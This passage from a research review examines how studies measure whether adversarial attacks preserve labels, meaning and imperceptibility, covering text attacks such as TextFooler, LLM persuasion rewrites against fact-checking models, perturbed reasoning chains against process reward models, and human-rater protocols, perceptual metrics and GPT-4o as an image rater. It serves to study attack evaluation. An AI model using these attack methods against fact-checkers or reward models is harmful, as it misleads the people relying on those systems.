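Ratings of meaning don't measure how often an attack changed the correct label. Asthana and colleagues asked about labels directly. Their sample of 5,581 altered texts covered twelve attacks, three models and six datasets. Five workers rated each text from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strongly positive for reviews and for tweets about climate change, and strongly toxic for abusive comments. The label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label. For tweets originally labelled neutral, the median had to be exactly 3.

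| Dataset | Labels preserved |
|---|---|
| Climate-change tweets | 48.3% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 52.4% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50.7% |
| Wikipedia comments | 81.2% |
| Hatebase tweets | 80.7% |
| Civil Comments (news-site comments) | 81.3% |

Overall, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. Abusive texts kept theirs more often, probably because they often contain several insults, so replacing one leaves the rest. The researchers attacked only toxic comments, since few attackers want to make a harmless comment look abusive.

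The median rule is strict about unclear texts. Suppose five people rate an altered positive review 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Nobody rated it negative, but the median is 3, so the label counts as lost. Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of unaltered texts, so we can't tell how many of the lost labels would have failed the same test before the attack.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* includes unaltered texts as a baseline. Its 378 participants each labelled five altered and five original reviews as positive or negative, and no one saw two versions of the same review. The altered texts came from nine attacks that replace words. Participants disagreed with the original label on 28.14% of altered texts and 11.22% of unaltered ones. The paper's headline figure is the 28.14%, presented as the share of altered texts that people would put in a different class, but it includes the ordinary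 disagreement that also occurs on unaltered texts.

The attack's own effect depends on what it did to the texts. Suppose it reversed the sentiment of a share s of them, and people read the reversed texts as accurately as ordinary ones. Then

0.8878 × (1 − s) + 0.1122 × s = 0.7186,

which gives s ≈ 22%. If it instead left a share s so unclear that people had to guess, they would still match the original label half the time:

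0.8878 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s = 0.7186,

which gives s ≈ 44%. The participants had no "cannot tell" option, so their answers fit either account.

Accuracy also varied widely around the average, depending on the attack. For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler, people labelled the altered texts about as accurately as the originals (84% to 88%). For BAE and CLARE, which both use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, they were right only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing.

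The studies disagree most about TextFooler itself:

| Study | Texts | How people answered | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Film-review sentences | Two judges classified both versions | 92% |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Short film and business reviews | Positive or negative | 85.9% |
| Asthana and colleagues | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Median of five ratings, with a neutral midpoint | 43% |
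| Asthana and colleagues | Full film reviews (IMDB) | Median of five ratings, with a neutral midpoint | 41% |

The two lowest figures come from small samples, at most 90 and 45 texts, but sampling error can't explain a gap this large. The neutral midpoint of the five-point scale probably explains much of it. When an edit makes a review's sentiment unclear, a rater with two options picks the original label half the time by chance, while a rater with a five-point scale can answer 3, which counts against the attack. The attacks also targeted different models, and TextFooler has to change more words when a model is harder to fool.

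The most negative result comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark built by applying 14 attack methods to a standard set of language tasks. It reports that around 90% of the examples from most existing attack algorithms either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators as well. This figure isn't comparable with the others, because an example counts as a failure here if its meaning changes, even if its label doesn't. The benchmark includes only examples that passed human checks, about 5,000 by Asthana and colleagues' count. A score on this filtered set is better evidence of real errors than a score on raw attack output.

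### Texts that keep their label but lose their meaning

Participants in the 2023 survey also rated whether altered texts meant the same as their originals, from 1 ("No") through 2 ("Somehow") and 3 ("Almost") to 4 ("Yes"). The nine attacks averaged 2.11. TextFooler's texts kept their label about as reliably as unaltered ones, but scored only 2.47 for meaning.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* found that texts with more changed words were less clear, further from the original meaning and more suspicious, but it found no effect on whether people gave the original label. A limit on the number of edits may therefore help to preserve meaning but do little to preserve the label, because the label depends on which words change.

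Attacks can also rank differently on preserving meaning and preserving the label. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each altered review was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. They first tuned three attacks to similar success rates, so that none could look better just by attacking less. TextFooler did best on paraphrase and naturalness, but their own method best preserved the sentiment.

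A third question is whether people notice the change. Participants in the 2023 survey suspected a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the originals. Even with the four attacks that mostly preserved labels, they suspected 47% to 64% of the texts. That rate might be acceptable to a spammer, but probably not to someone forging a colleague's email.

One odd result in the survey may come from reading the answers to a question backwards. The paper reports that people were *less* likely to suspect altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors (44.6%, against 73.0% for those without). But the question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means that the grammar is fine. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, people were actually more likely to suspect texts with bad grammar, as expected. The same mistake would explain why people seemed to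 find fewer errors in heavily edited texts while an automatic checker found more.

### Reworded claims in fact-checking

Language models can now rewrite whole sentences fluently, which avoids most grammatical errors, but the original label may no longer fit the new text. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, instructed a model to reword true and false claims without changing the facts, using 23 persuasion techniques such as slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness.

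The researchers required only that true claims stay true and false ones stay false. They didn't require the same meaning, because persuasion works by shifting emphasis. One false claim said that the politician Steven Horsford retired as Nevada's Senate majority leader in 2009, the year he actually took the post. Rewritten as a slogan, it became "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" The slogan scored a low 0.45 on an automatic similarity measure, but its claim is still false.

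To check the labels, a trained annotator judged 690 reworded claims, 30 for each technique, against the evidence as "true", "false" or "not enough information". The annotator didn't see the original wording, which might have influenced the verdict.

| Techniques | Claims | Label preserved | Label reversed | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kept | 450 | 90.2% | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| 8 dropped | 240 | 41% | 3% | 55% |
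| All 23 | 690 | 73% | 2% | 25% |

Leite and colleagues dropped every technique that preserved 80% of labels or fewer. Appeals to fear preserved only 2 of 30. The techniques rarely reversed a label. Nearly all the failures were claims that had become too vague or subjective to check, which would not have shown up if the only label options had been "true" and "false".

The 90.2% is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same claims to choose the techniques and calculate the rate. With 30 claims per technique, a single verdict could decide whether they kept a technique. The study also had only one annotator, so it could not measure agreement between annotators.

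A failure rate of about 10% matters more when an attacker can choose among versions. In the paper's worst-case test, the attacker picks whichever of the 15 rewordings misleads the fact-checking model most. If each rewording independently had a 90.2% chance of keeping its label, the chance that at least one of the 15 had lost it would be 1 − 0.902¹⁵, or about 79%. The attacker has no reason to avoid such a rewording and may well pick it, because a model that labels it correctly is scored as wrong. On one dataset, worst-case accuracy fell to between 13% and 16% even when the model had the right evidence. Some of that fall may come from claims that no longer had the original label. Having people label the versions the attacker chose would show how much.

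The original labels can also be wrong. One of the paper's examples of a successful attack uses the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. The dataset labels this claim false, and the attack counts as a success because the model predicts "true" after the rewording. Yet according to the evidence printed beside the claim, the album is her third major-label record.

### Altered chains of reasoning

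Label and meaning can also separate in a chain of reasoning, because a broken argument can still reach the right answer. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a language model's solution to a mathematical problem. They altered solutions in three ways that should not affect correctness: adding redundant steps, reordering steps, and inserting confident phrases such as "clearly". If the score changes but the correctness doesn't, they count that as a weakness in the reward model.

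Three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing checked 500 altered chains without knowing the scores or which alteration each chain had. They judged separately whether the final answer was the same and whether the reasoning was still valid. Their agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

| Alteration | Final answer preserved | Reasoning preserved |
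|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps added | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Steps reordered | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Confident phrases inserted | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Reordering is the least safe of the three, because a step can end up before the result it depends on. Shihab and colleagues label a chain as correct if its final answer is correct, so a reordered chain can keep its label even if its argument no longer makes sense. A model meant to judge steps would be right to score such a chain lower.

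The researchers removed the chains that the annotators flagged as invalid, but the annotators had checked only 500 of some 5,000. Unless an automatic filter caught the rest, roughly one in nine of the unchecked reordered chains may still contain broken reasoning. For Math-Shepherd, one of the five reward models, reordering produced the largest drop in the correlation between score and correctness, 0.152. Part of that drop could be a reasonable response to broken reasoning.

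## How to design and analyse a test with human raters

Estimates of how often TextFooler preserves a review's label range from 41% to 92%, partly because researchers asked different people different questions. To test an attack with human raters, researchers have to choose the question, the display, the answer options and the raters, and each choice can change the result. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) provide a detailed protocol and free software for tests with images, which they tried on six unrestricted attacks with 346 participants.

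### Choosing the question

Fazlija and colleagues begin with a definition. Take an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. An altered version x′, made without a norm limit on the pixels, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. *Same label.* The label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. *Wrong answer.* The model gives x′ some other label.
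3. *Not noticeable.* On a scale of how modified an image looks, the average ratings of altered and unaltered images differ by at most a tolerance Δ.

Requiring a single correct label means an attack doesn't succeed by moving the model from one right answer to another. The second condition compares the model's label with the one people give the altered image, as the error-region definition does. The third compares altered images with others from the same collection rather than with an ideal photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are old and oddly lit, so an altered picture can look as odd as they do and still meet this condition.

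The first condition can be met even after a large drop in agreement. If 95% of people call the original a lizard and only 40% do after the attack, the label still counts as preserved as long as no other answer is more common.

The first and third conditions need different questions, roughly "What is this?" and "Has anyone modified it?" Fazlija and colleagues asked only the second, so they didn't test whether people would still give the altered images their original labels. This omission matters most for ACA, an attack that redraws the picture with an image generator. They report that ACA's images only vaguely resemble the originals and usually show the main object abstractly.

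### What raters see, and for how long

Fazlija and colleagues showed raters one image at a time, which suits a test of attacks whose victims never see the original. Showing the original and changed images side by side makes changes easier to find, so it suits a test of the claim that nobody could tell them apart.

Borji showed each participant each altered picture at only one strength, so that memory would not influence the answers. Some participants saw random noise instead of the attack, which helps separate the effect of the attack from the effect of disturbing the picture in any way.

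A time limit makes sense if the test is meant to measure what people see at a glance. Fazlija and colleagues set no limit, and their raters spent an average of 6 to 7 seconds per image on four of the attacks and more than 8 seconds on ACA and AdvPP, whose changes were among the harder to spot.

### Answer options

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a test with pairs of face photographs, one original and one perturbed. Twenty-six volunteers saw 30 pairs at each of three perturbation budgets (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255). For each pair, they chose which image they thought was perturbed or answered "same". The paper counts "same" as an error and treats a high error rate as evidence that people can't see the change.

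That rate also depends on how willing people are to guess. Suppose someone sees the change in 20% of pairs. If they guess whenever they see nothing, they are right on 20% + 80%/2 = 60% of pairs. If they answer "same" instead, they are right on only 20%. The error rate doubles from 40% to 80%, although the person sees equally well. Including identical pairs would have helped, because they show how often people report a difference that isn't there. Laidlaw and colleagues included such pairs in their test of perceptual distance.

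*IAP* (2025) tested an attack that confines its changes to a small patch. Twenty-eight participants saw 20 pairs of images and could answer that the left image was adversarial, the right one was, both looked clean or both looked adversarial. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an older patch attack. The comparison is convincing because the 94.5% shows that participants were paying attention and understood the task. But anyone with a faint suspicion could still answer "both look clean", so the 4.2% doesn't show how many could see something. A forced choice between left and right, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, would test that better.

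Fazlija and colleagues used a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". A scale records mild suspicion that a yes-or-no answer would miss, but the average rating can hide obvious fakes among convincing images. Suppose every unaltered image gets +1, three-quarters of the altered images get +2 and the rest get −2. The altered images also average +1, so they meet the third condition exactly, even though raters judged a quarter of them "definitely modified". Researchers should therefore publish the distribution of ratings as well as the average.

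### Choosing and checking the raters

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and paid them about £9 an hour. Participants had already declared that they were fluent in English and not colour-blind, but they still had to read five colour-vision plates without a mistake and then pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Someone guessing would pass the image test about 11% of the time.

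Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 finished with usable ratings. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the pairs check and 5 failed later attention checks. The other 16 withdrew, never started or had technical problems. Many who failed the colour test had never used the option "I don't see a digit", which suggests careless reading more than colour-blindness.

Screening changes whom the results describe, because the raters who remained had shown that they could spot edits. Fazlija and colleagues had also advertised the study with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", listed typical signs of editing in the instructions, and used a leaderboard to reward correct answers. These raters were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling past a picture. An attack that fooled them would probably fool casual viewers too, but casual viewers might also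 miss edits that these raters caught. For one attack, the exact pass mark made little difference. When the researchers included seven people who had got only four pairs right, the gap between altered and unaltered images fell from 2.59 to 2.54 points.

Other studies used very different raters. All the participants in *IAP* had a background in machine learning, and 82% already knew about adversarial examples. If such people rarely notice a change, that is stronger evidence that it is hard to see, but they may not resemble the attack's real victims.

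Practice images also affect what raters look for. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants practised on two good originals and two attacked images with obvious noise. This may have taught them to expect it and to accept subtler changes. By contrast, Fazlija and colleagues included subtle edits among their examples.

Each of their participants then rated 50 unaltered images, 50 altered images and 6 attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted pictures that any attentive person should call modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who failed two or more checks was excluded, and someone who clicked at random would avoid exclusion less than 1% of the time.

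Unaltered images can also serve as hidden checks, as they did in Borji's study. However, excluding people who answer wrongly on these images raises the baseline accuracy that the images are meant to measure. Using separate images for the checks avoids this problem.

### False alarms on clean images

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They altered pictures so that a model would describe them as showing something else. To test whether people notice the changes, they showed participants 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". Participants labelled 42% of the altered images "perturbed" at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

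To interpret either figure, we need to know how often people flagged clean images. They flagged 2% of them in the first condition and 6.9% in the second. If they had flagged 27% of clean images too, the 27.4% would suggest that they did not notice the changes at 8/255.

A simple correction assumes that people see the change in a share s of altered images and flag the rest as often as they flag clean ones, at a rate f. The share they flag is then s + (1 − s) × f, so

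s = (share flagged − f) / (1 − f).

| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Change seen (s) | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 41% | 95% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 22% | 80% |

Halving the budget lowers the raw figures by about a third and the corrected ones by nearly half. At the smaller budget, people apparently became less sure what to look for and flagged more clean images by mistake. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* reports a similar baseline, with 7.4% of ratings for untouched originals being 4 or 5, the scores that count against an image.

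A second test by Zhao and colleagues had no clean images. Ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and were told that exactly half were perturbed. Asked to select the 20 that looked most perturbed, they selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the last two. These figures rank the attacks but can't show how visible any of them is, because participants had to select half the images even if all four attacks were invisible.

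### Why finding no difference does not prove similarity

The developer of an attack hopes that people will rate altered and unaltered images similarly. However, finding no significant difference in an ordinary significance test does not show that the changes are imperceptible. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that there may be no meaningful difference, or the study may have been too small, or the ratings too variable, to detect one. A researcher who treated a non-significant result as proof could make almost any attack look imperceptible by using fewer raters.

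An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then testing whether the data rule out differences that large. Suppose this margin is 0.2 points. Two one-sided tests, known together as TOST, do the following:

- The first tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is −0.2 or lower. Its test statistic is (d + 0.2)/SE, where d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, a measure of how much d would vary from one study to another.
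- The second tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is 0.2 or higher. Its test statistic is (0.2 − d)/SE.

If both statistics exceed about 1.645, the researcher can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level and treat the ratings as equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

Suppose unaltered images score 0.10 points higher than altered ones. The conclusion depends on the standard error:

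| SE | Ordinary test | First one-sided test | Second one-sided test | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.00 (p = 0.046) | 6.00 (p < 0.001) | 2.00 (p = 0.023) | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| 0.08 | 1.25 (p = 0.21) | 3.75 (p < 0.001) | 1.25 (p = 0.11) | −0.03 to 0.23 |

With a standard error of 0.05, the difference is statistically significant, yet the ratings are equivalent, because the true difference is probably above zero but below 0.2. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology paper on whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, describes such effects as "simply too small to care about". With a standard error of 0.08, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. An ordinary significance test alone would have been misleading in both cases, because the attack would have seemed to fail in the precise study and succeed in the imprecise one.

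The result also depends on the margin, so researchers have to justify it. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with lower back pain mark its intensity on a 100 mm line, and a change of 9 mm is where they say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal".

Fazlija and colleagues chose their margin of 0.2 differently. They repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measured how far each group's average rating of unaltered images was from the overall average. The largest gap was about 0.19 points. The margin therefore reflects variation between groups of raters, rather than a judgement about what difference in ratings a person would care about. Larger groups would have produced a smaller margin.

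### How the six attacks did

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. The table gives the average ratings, the gap between them and the share of attempts that fooled the model.

| Attack | How it changes an image | Altered | Unaltered | Gap | Fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Generator: sharper edges, distorted background | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | Generator: redraws the whole image | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |
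| SemAdv | Shifts all the colours | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| DA | Generator: changes edges and textures | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
| cAdv | Adds patches of colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| NCF | Recolours whole regions | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |

Fazlija and colleagues present the failed tests as evidence that people can tell the images apart. A failed equivalence test alone doesn't establish that, as the second row of the worked example shows. The size of the gaps does. Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the margin, so a more generous margin would hardly have changed the outcome. (The p-values for the second one-sided test were also close to 1, which is strong evidence that the true gap exceeds 0.2. A p-value of 0.11 would not have been.)

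The unaltered images came from the same collection in every experiment, but their average rating varied between experiments, from 0.59 to 1.03. Raters who saw NCF's garish colours could be fairly sure that a normal-looking picture was real, whereas those who saw AdvPP's subtler changes began to doubt real photographs. The baseline therefore has to come from the same people, in the same session, as the ratings of the altered images. Comparing AdvPP's altered images with the unaltered score from the NCF experiment would widen the gap by 0.44 points, more than twice the margin.

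These results may not apply to attacks on ordinary models. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes. They note that the examples in some of the original papers look less conspicuous, either for this reason or because those papers show their best images.

### How many raters and how many images

One of these studies costs about £215, which is partly why Fazlija and colleagues also tried a language model as a rater. They concluded from their simulations that 50 participants per attack are enough. This number is optimistic because they drew each group of 50 from only 61 to 74 people. Such groups largely overlap, so their averages vary only about half as much as the averages of separate groups of 50 new people would.

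A seventh experiment, again with 50 participants, tested an attack designed to fool models the attacker can't access. Altered images averaged −0.52 and unaltered ones 0.49, a gap of about 1.0. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21, so the 90% interval extends about 0.35 either side of the observed gap. That is narrow enough to detect a gap of 1.0, but the study couldn't have shown equivalence at a margin of 0.2 even if the observed gap had been zero. For a truly unnoticeable attack to have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test at that margin, the standard error would have to be about 0.07.

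The standard error is this large even though 50 people gave 2,500 ratings of each kind. Individual ratings in the first six experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.3 points. If all the ratings were independent, the standard error would be only about 0.035. But ratings by the same suspicious person tend to be low together, and so do ratings of the same odd-looking image. Roughly,

SE² ≈ σ_P²/P + σ_I²/I + σ_E²/N,

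where P is the number of people, I the number of images and N the number of ratings. The three σ terms measure how much the gap varies between people, how much ratings vary between images, and how much variation remains. Recruiting more people doesn't shrink the middle term, and this attack had produced only 108 altered images. Fazlija and colleagues analysed their data with a mixed-effects model, which estimates these sources of variation separately.

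The best way to divide a fixed number of ratings depends on what researchers want to know. In the NCF experiment, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 altered images, fewer than two per image. This estimates an average efficiently, but it can't show which images look real. To settle the label of each image, several people have to judge it under a voting rule chosen in advance. Researchers should also report how many original and how many altered images got no agreed label, since dropping these images hides the cases in which the attack made the picture unclear.

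### What six participants can show

For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people labelled masked photographs with no time limit. Each person labelled 25 images at each level of opacity, for a total of 150 answers per level. The table compares their accuracy with that of an ordinary network and of the same network after training on masked images.

| Mask opacity (out of 255) | People | Ordinary network | Network trained on masks |
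|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 99.1% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 52.1% | 97.4% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 26.2% | 87.2% |

Six people are enough to show that most of these photographs are still recognisable under the strongest mask. They are also enough to show that the ordinary network does far worse than people, because sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap of 67 points.

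With only 150 human answers at each opacity, the test can't establish small differences in accuracy. The paper states that people were more robust than the models at every level, but its figures show the trained network ahead at opacities of 64 and 96. Those leads are under two points, or two or three answers out of 150, which is too small to show that the network is better. Even the six-point human lead at 128 is uncertain. People made ten errors at that opacity, and treating their 150 answers as independent gives a 95% interval for their accuracy of about 88% to 96%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the answers came from only six people and 25 images.

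Average accuracy also doesn't show how many images lost their label. If the ten errors fell on ten different images, a majority still recognised every image, but if they fell on two images, with five people wrong about each, most of the group could no longer recognise 8% of the images. And if no image in a sample of 25 loses its label, the true rate could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence). With a true rate of 7%, like the one Bartoldson and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, a sample of 25 would contain no such image about 15% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 images with no failures.

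### Three short protocols

To test whether people *notice* a change:

1. Mix altered and unaltered images, and don't tell raters how many of each there are. Show them singly, or in pairs if a victim could compare them with the originals. With pairs, include some identical ones.
2. Ask whether the image looks modified, or whether the two images differ.
3. Report the answers for unaltered images or identical pairs next to those for altered ones.
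4. To claim that a change is unnoticeable, set a margin in advance, based on what raters regard as a real difference, and run both one-sided tests. Allow for variation between people and between images.

To test whether the *label* is the same:

1. Draw a random sample of altered images, whether or not they fooled the model.
2. Have people label the originals and the altered versions without a time limit, and never show one person both versions of an image.
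3. Offer the original class, the model's answer, other plausible classes and "cannot tell".
4. Choose the voting rule in advance, and report separately how many labels changed and how many became unclear. Compare both figures with those for the originals.

To test whether the *meaning* is the same:

1. Show both versions and highlight the differences.
2. Ask whether the change preserves the meaning, not whether the two versions are similar.
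3. Include some harmless rewordings and some edits that clearly reverse the meaning, to check that raters can tell them apart.
4. Use raters who know the subject if the content is technical, and report how far they agree.
5. If the label matters too, get it from other people who haven't seen the original.

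## Can an automatic measure or a model replace the raters?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a computed score or a language model instead. These substitutes are fairly good at catching obvious failures but much less reliable at confirming that people would accept an altered input.

### Testing every pixel norm at once

Sharif and colleagues had compared three norms, each at a chosen size. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested all pixel norms together without choosing a size. They measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person detects.

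Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step. They stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, which they could view again at any time. Each person did this for ten perturbation patterns on each photograph. In four extra trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who stopped more than two steps from that point in any of the four, which left 42 of 68 participants.

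Suppose a pattern changes s values in the image, each by a steps out of 255. Its size in any norm p above zero is

‖δ‖_p = (s × a^p)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p).

If people noticed a change once its norm passed some threshold, two patterns with the same s would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues therefore compared patterns that each changed 288 values:

| Photograph | Pattern | Median a when noticed |
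|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values, scattered | 62 |
| Cat | 288 red values, around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | 288 red values, scattered | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 |

No choice of p can explain these differences. People probably look at the eyes first, and they notice a pixel sooner when all its colours change. The ℓ0 norm fails for a simpler reason, which is that it does not depend on a. On the panda, people noticed a changed square in the middle at 6 steps, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. The second change is larger under every norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made it easier to notice.

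They tried three other measures: structural similarity (SSIM), earth mover's distance (which compares the two images' overall distributions of pixel values), and the distance between the two images in the last hidden layer of a neural network. A measure that matched human perception would give the same score to every version of a photograph whose changes were just noticeable, but none of the three did. For the macaw photograph, the median network distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD attack. The attack was designed to change that network's output, so it produced a large network distance before people noticed any change.

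The norm with p = 3 varied least, but still considerably. This ranking also depends on how Sen and colleagues put the measures on a common scale. They divided each score by the distance from the original to an all-black image.

They also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

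The experiment tested whether people noticed a change, not whether they would label the picture differently, and people who can't go back to the original would probably notice less. It still gives a rough check on ImageNet's usual limit. The median participant noticed a one-step gradient attack on the panda when the changes added up to about 1.07 million steps of 1/255. The picture has 268,203 values, so the average change was about 4/255 per value. For this picture, the usual limit is therefore close to the point where a careful observer starts to see the attack.

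### Perceptual measures under attack

LPIPS agrees with people better than norms do, with a correlation of 0.94 in Laidlaw and colleagues' test of noticeability. Ghildyal and Liu tested whether such measures still agree with people when somebody tries to fool them, in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023). They started with the human choices that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS, and kept the 12,227 cases in which all five people picked the same one of two distorted versions as closer to the original. They then altered that version until the measure ranked the other one closer.

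The PGD attack could change each pixel value by less than 4/255 of its range. The table gives the share of cases in which each measure agreed with people before the attack, and the share in which it still agreed afterward.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 80% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 38% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet version | 92% | 20% |
| LPIPS, VGG version | 90% | 11% |
| DISTS, designed to tolerate small distortions | 91% | 72% |

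LPIPS was better than ℓ2 on ordinary distortions and far worse under attack. Ghildyal and Liu assumed that people's choices would stay the same, because the changes were too small to see. They checked this by looking at examples themselves, without collecting new ratings.

The attack gives an invisible change a large LPIPS distance. If LPIPS sets the budget, some invisible changes will fall outside it, and a defence trained within that budget may not cover them. An attacker who has to stay inside the budget wants a visible change with a small LPIPS distance instead. Ghildyal and Liu didn't test this, but the attacker can search for such changes with the same gradients.

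Adding a second measure as a check helps only partly, and it helps less the more that measure resembles the one under attack. When Ghildyal and Liu combined warping with 20 steps of PGD to attack the AlexNet version of LPIPS, the resulting images also reversed 43% of the correct choices by the VGG version, 33% of those by DISTS, and only 12% of those by ℓ2.

Researchers still report such scores as evidence of what people perceive. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), for example, assesses "human imperceptibility" with six image metrics, including SSIM and LPIPS.

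### Image metrics compared with 34,600 ratings

Fazlija and colleagues had 34,600 human ratings from their six main experiments, so they could compare them with the results of automatic methods on the same attacks. The table lists the attacks from least to most noticeable. "People's gap" is the difference between the average ratings of unaltered and altered images.

| Attack | People's gap | Points from eight metrics | Best correlation for single images | GPT-4o's gap | Altered images GPT-4o caught |
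|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 17 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 29% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 11 | 0.14 | 2.44 | 61% |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 21 | 0.46 | 2.71 | 89% |
| DA | 2.39 | 21 | 0.27 | 3.32 | 89% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 19 | 0.17 | 3.22 | 90% |
| NCF | 2.72 | 31 | 0.15 | 3.31 | 95% |

Each of eight standard metrics ranked the attacks, with five points for the best and none for the worst. NCF, whose garish colours people spotted most easily, scored the most points by a wide margin. AdvPP, the least noticeable attack, came second to last.

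This comparison is not quite a fair test of the metrics. Seven of the eight compare the whole set of altered images with all 2,966 originals. NCF fooled the model on 92% of the originals, so its set covered nearly the same scenes. AdvPP produced only about 240 images, which would differ from the full set even unaltered. The ranking therefore probably reflects how often each attack succeeded as well as how its images looked. That is still a reason not to use these metrics to judge whether people will notice an attack.

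Metrics that score one image at a time avoid this problem, but they also did poorly. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of them, including LPIPS, with people's average rating of each altered image. The best metric reached a rank correlation above 0.3 for only one attack, SemAdv.

The correlations are low partly because the average human ratings are uncertain. NCF's images had an average of only 1.7 ratings each. If two people's ratings of the same image correlate at 0.3, even a perfect metric would correlate at only about 0.65 with those averages. With about ten ratings per image, it would correlate at about 0.9. But images from AdvPP, the attack that people found hardest to spot, did have about ten ratings each, and the best metric still reached a correlation of only 0.10, so the metrics barely predicted which of those images looked real to people.

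This is compatible with the 0.94 for LPIPS because Laidlaw and colleagues compared averages for attacks of different kinds and strengths. That is much easier than ranking single images made by the same attack.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4 as raters

Fazlija and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every picture on the same scale people had used. It rated 96% of the unaltered images positively, so it raised few false alarms. For four of the attacks, it rated 89% to 95% of the altered images negatively, but it did so for only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's.

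GPT-4o thus failed most often on the attacks that people also found hardest. It gave the AdvPP images an average rating of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52, so a researcher who had tested AdvPP with GPT-4o alone might have concluded that the images looked real.

GPT-4o rated the unaltered images, and the altered images from every attack except DA, more generously than people did. Its ratings are more encouraging when each attack's average is compared with its average for unaltered images, 1.81. By that comparison, GPT-4o puts the three least noticeable attacks in the same order as people did, and the other three last. A researcher could therefore have used it to decide which attacks to try first, but not to determine whether any of them was unnoticeable.

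Rating up to 2,966 altered images with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 ($293) for a study with people. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a preliminary screen.

GPT-4, an earlier model, also had difficulty labelling attacked images. On the 2,629 images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier, it gave the original label 44% of the time, compared with about 64% for the three people. GPT-4 didn't label the unaltered versions, so we can't tell how much of its difficulty came from the attack and how much from the images' small size.

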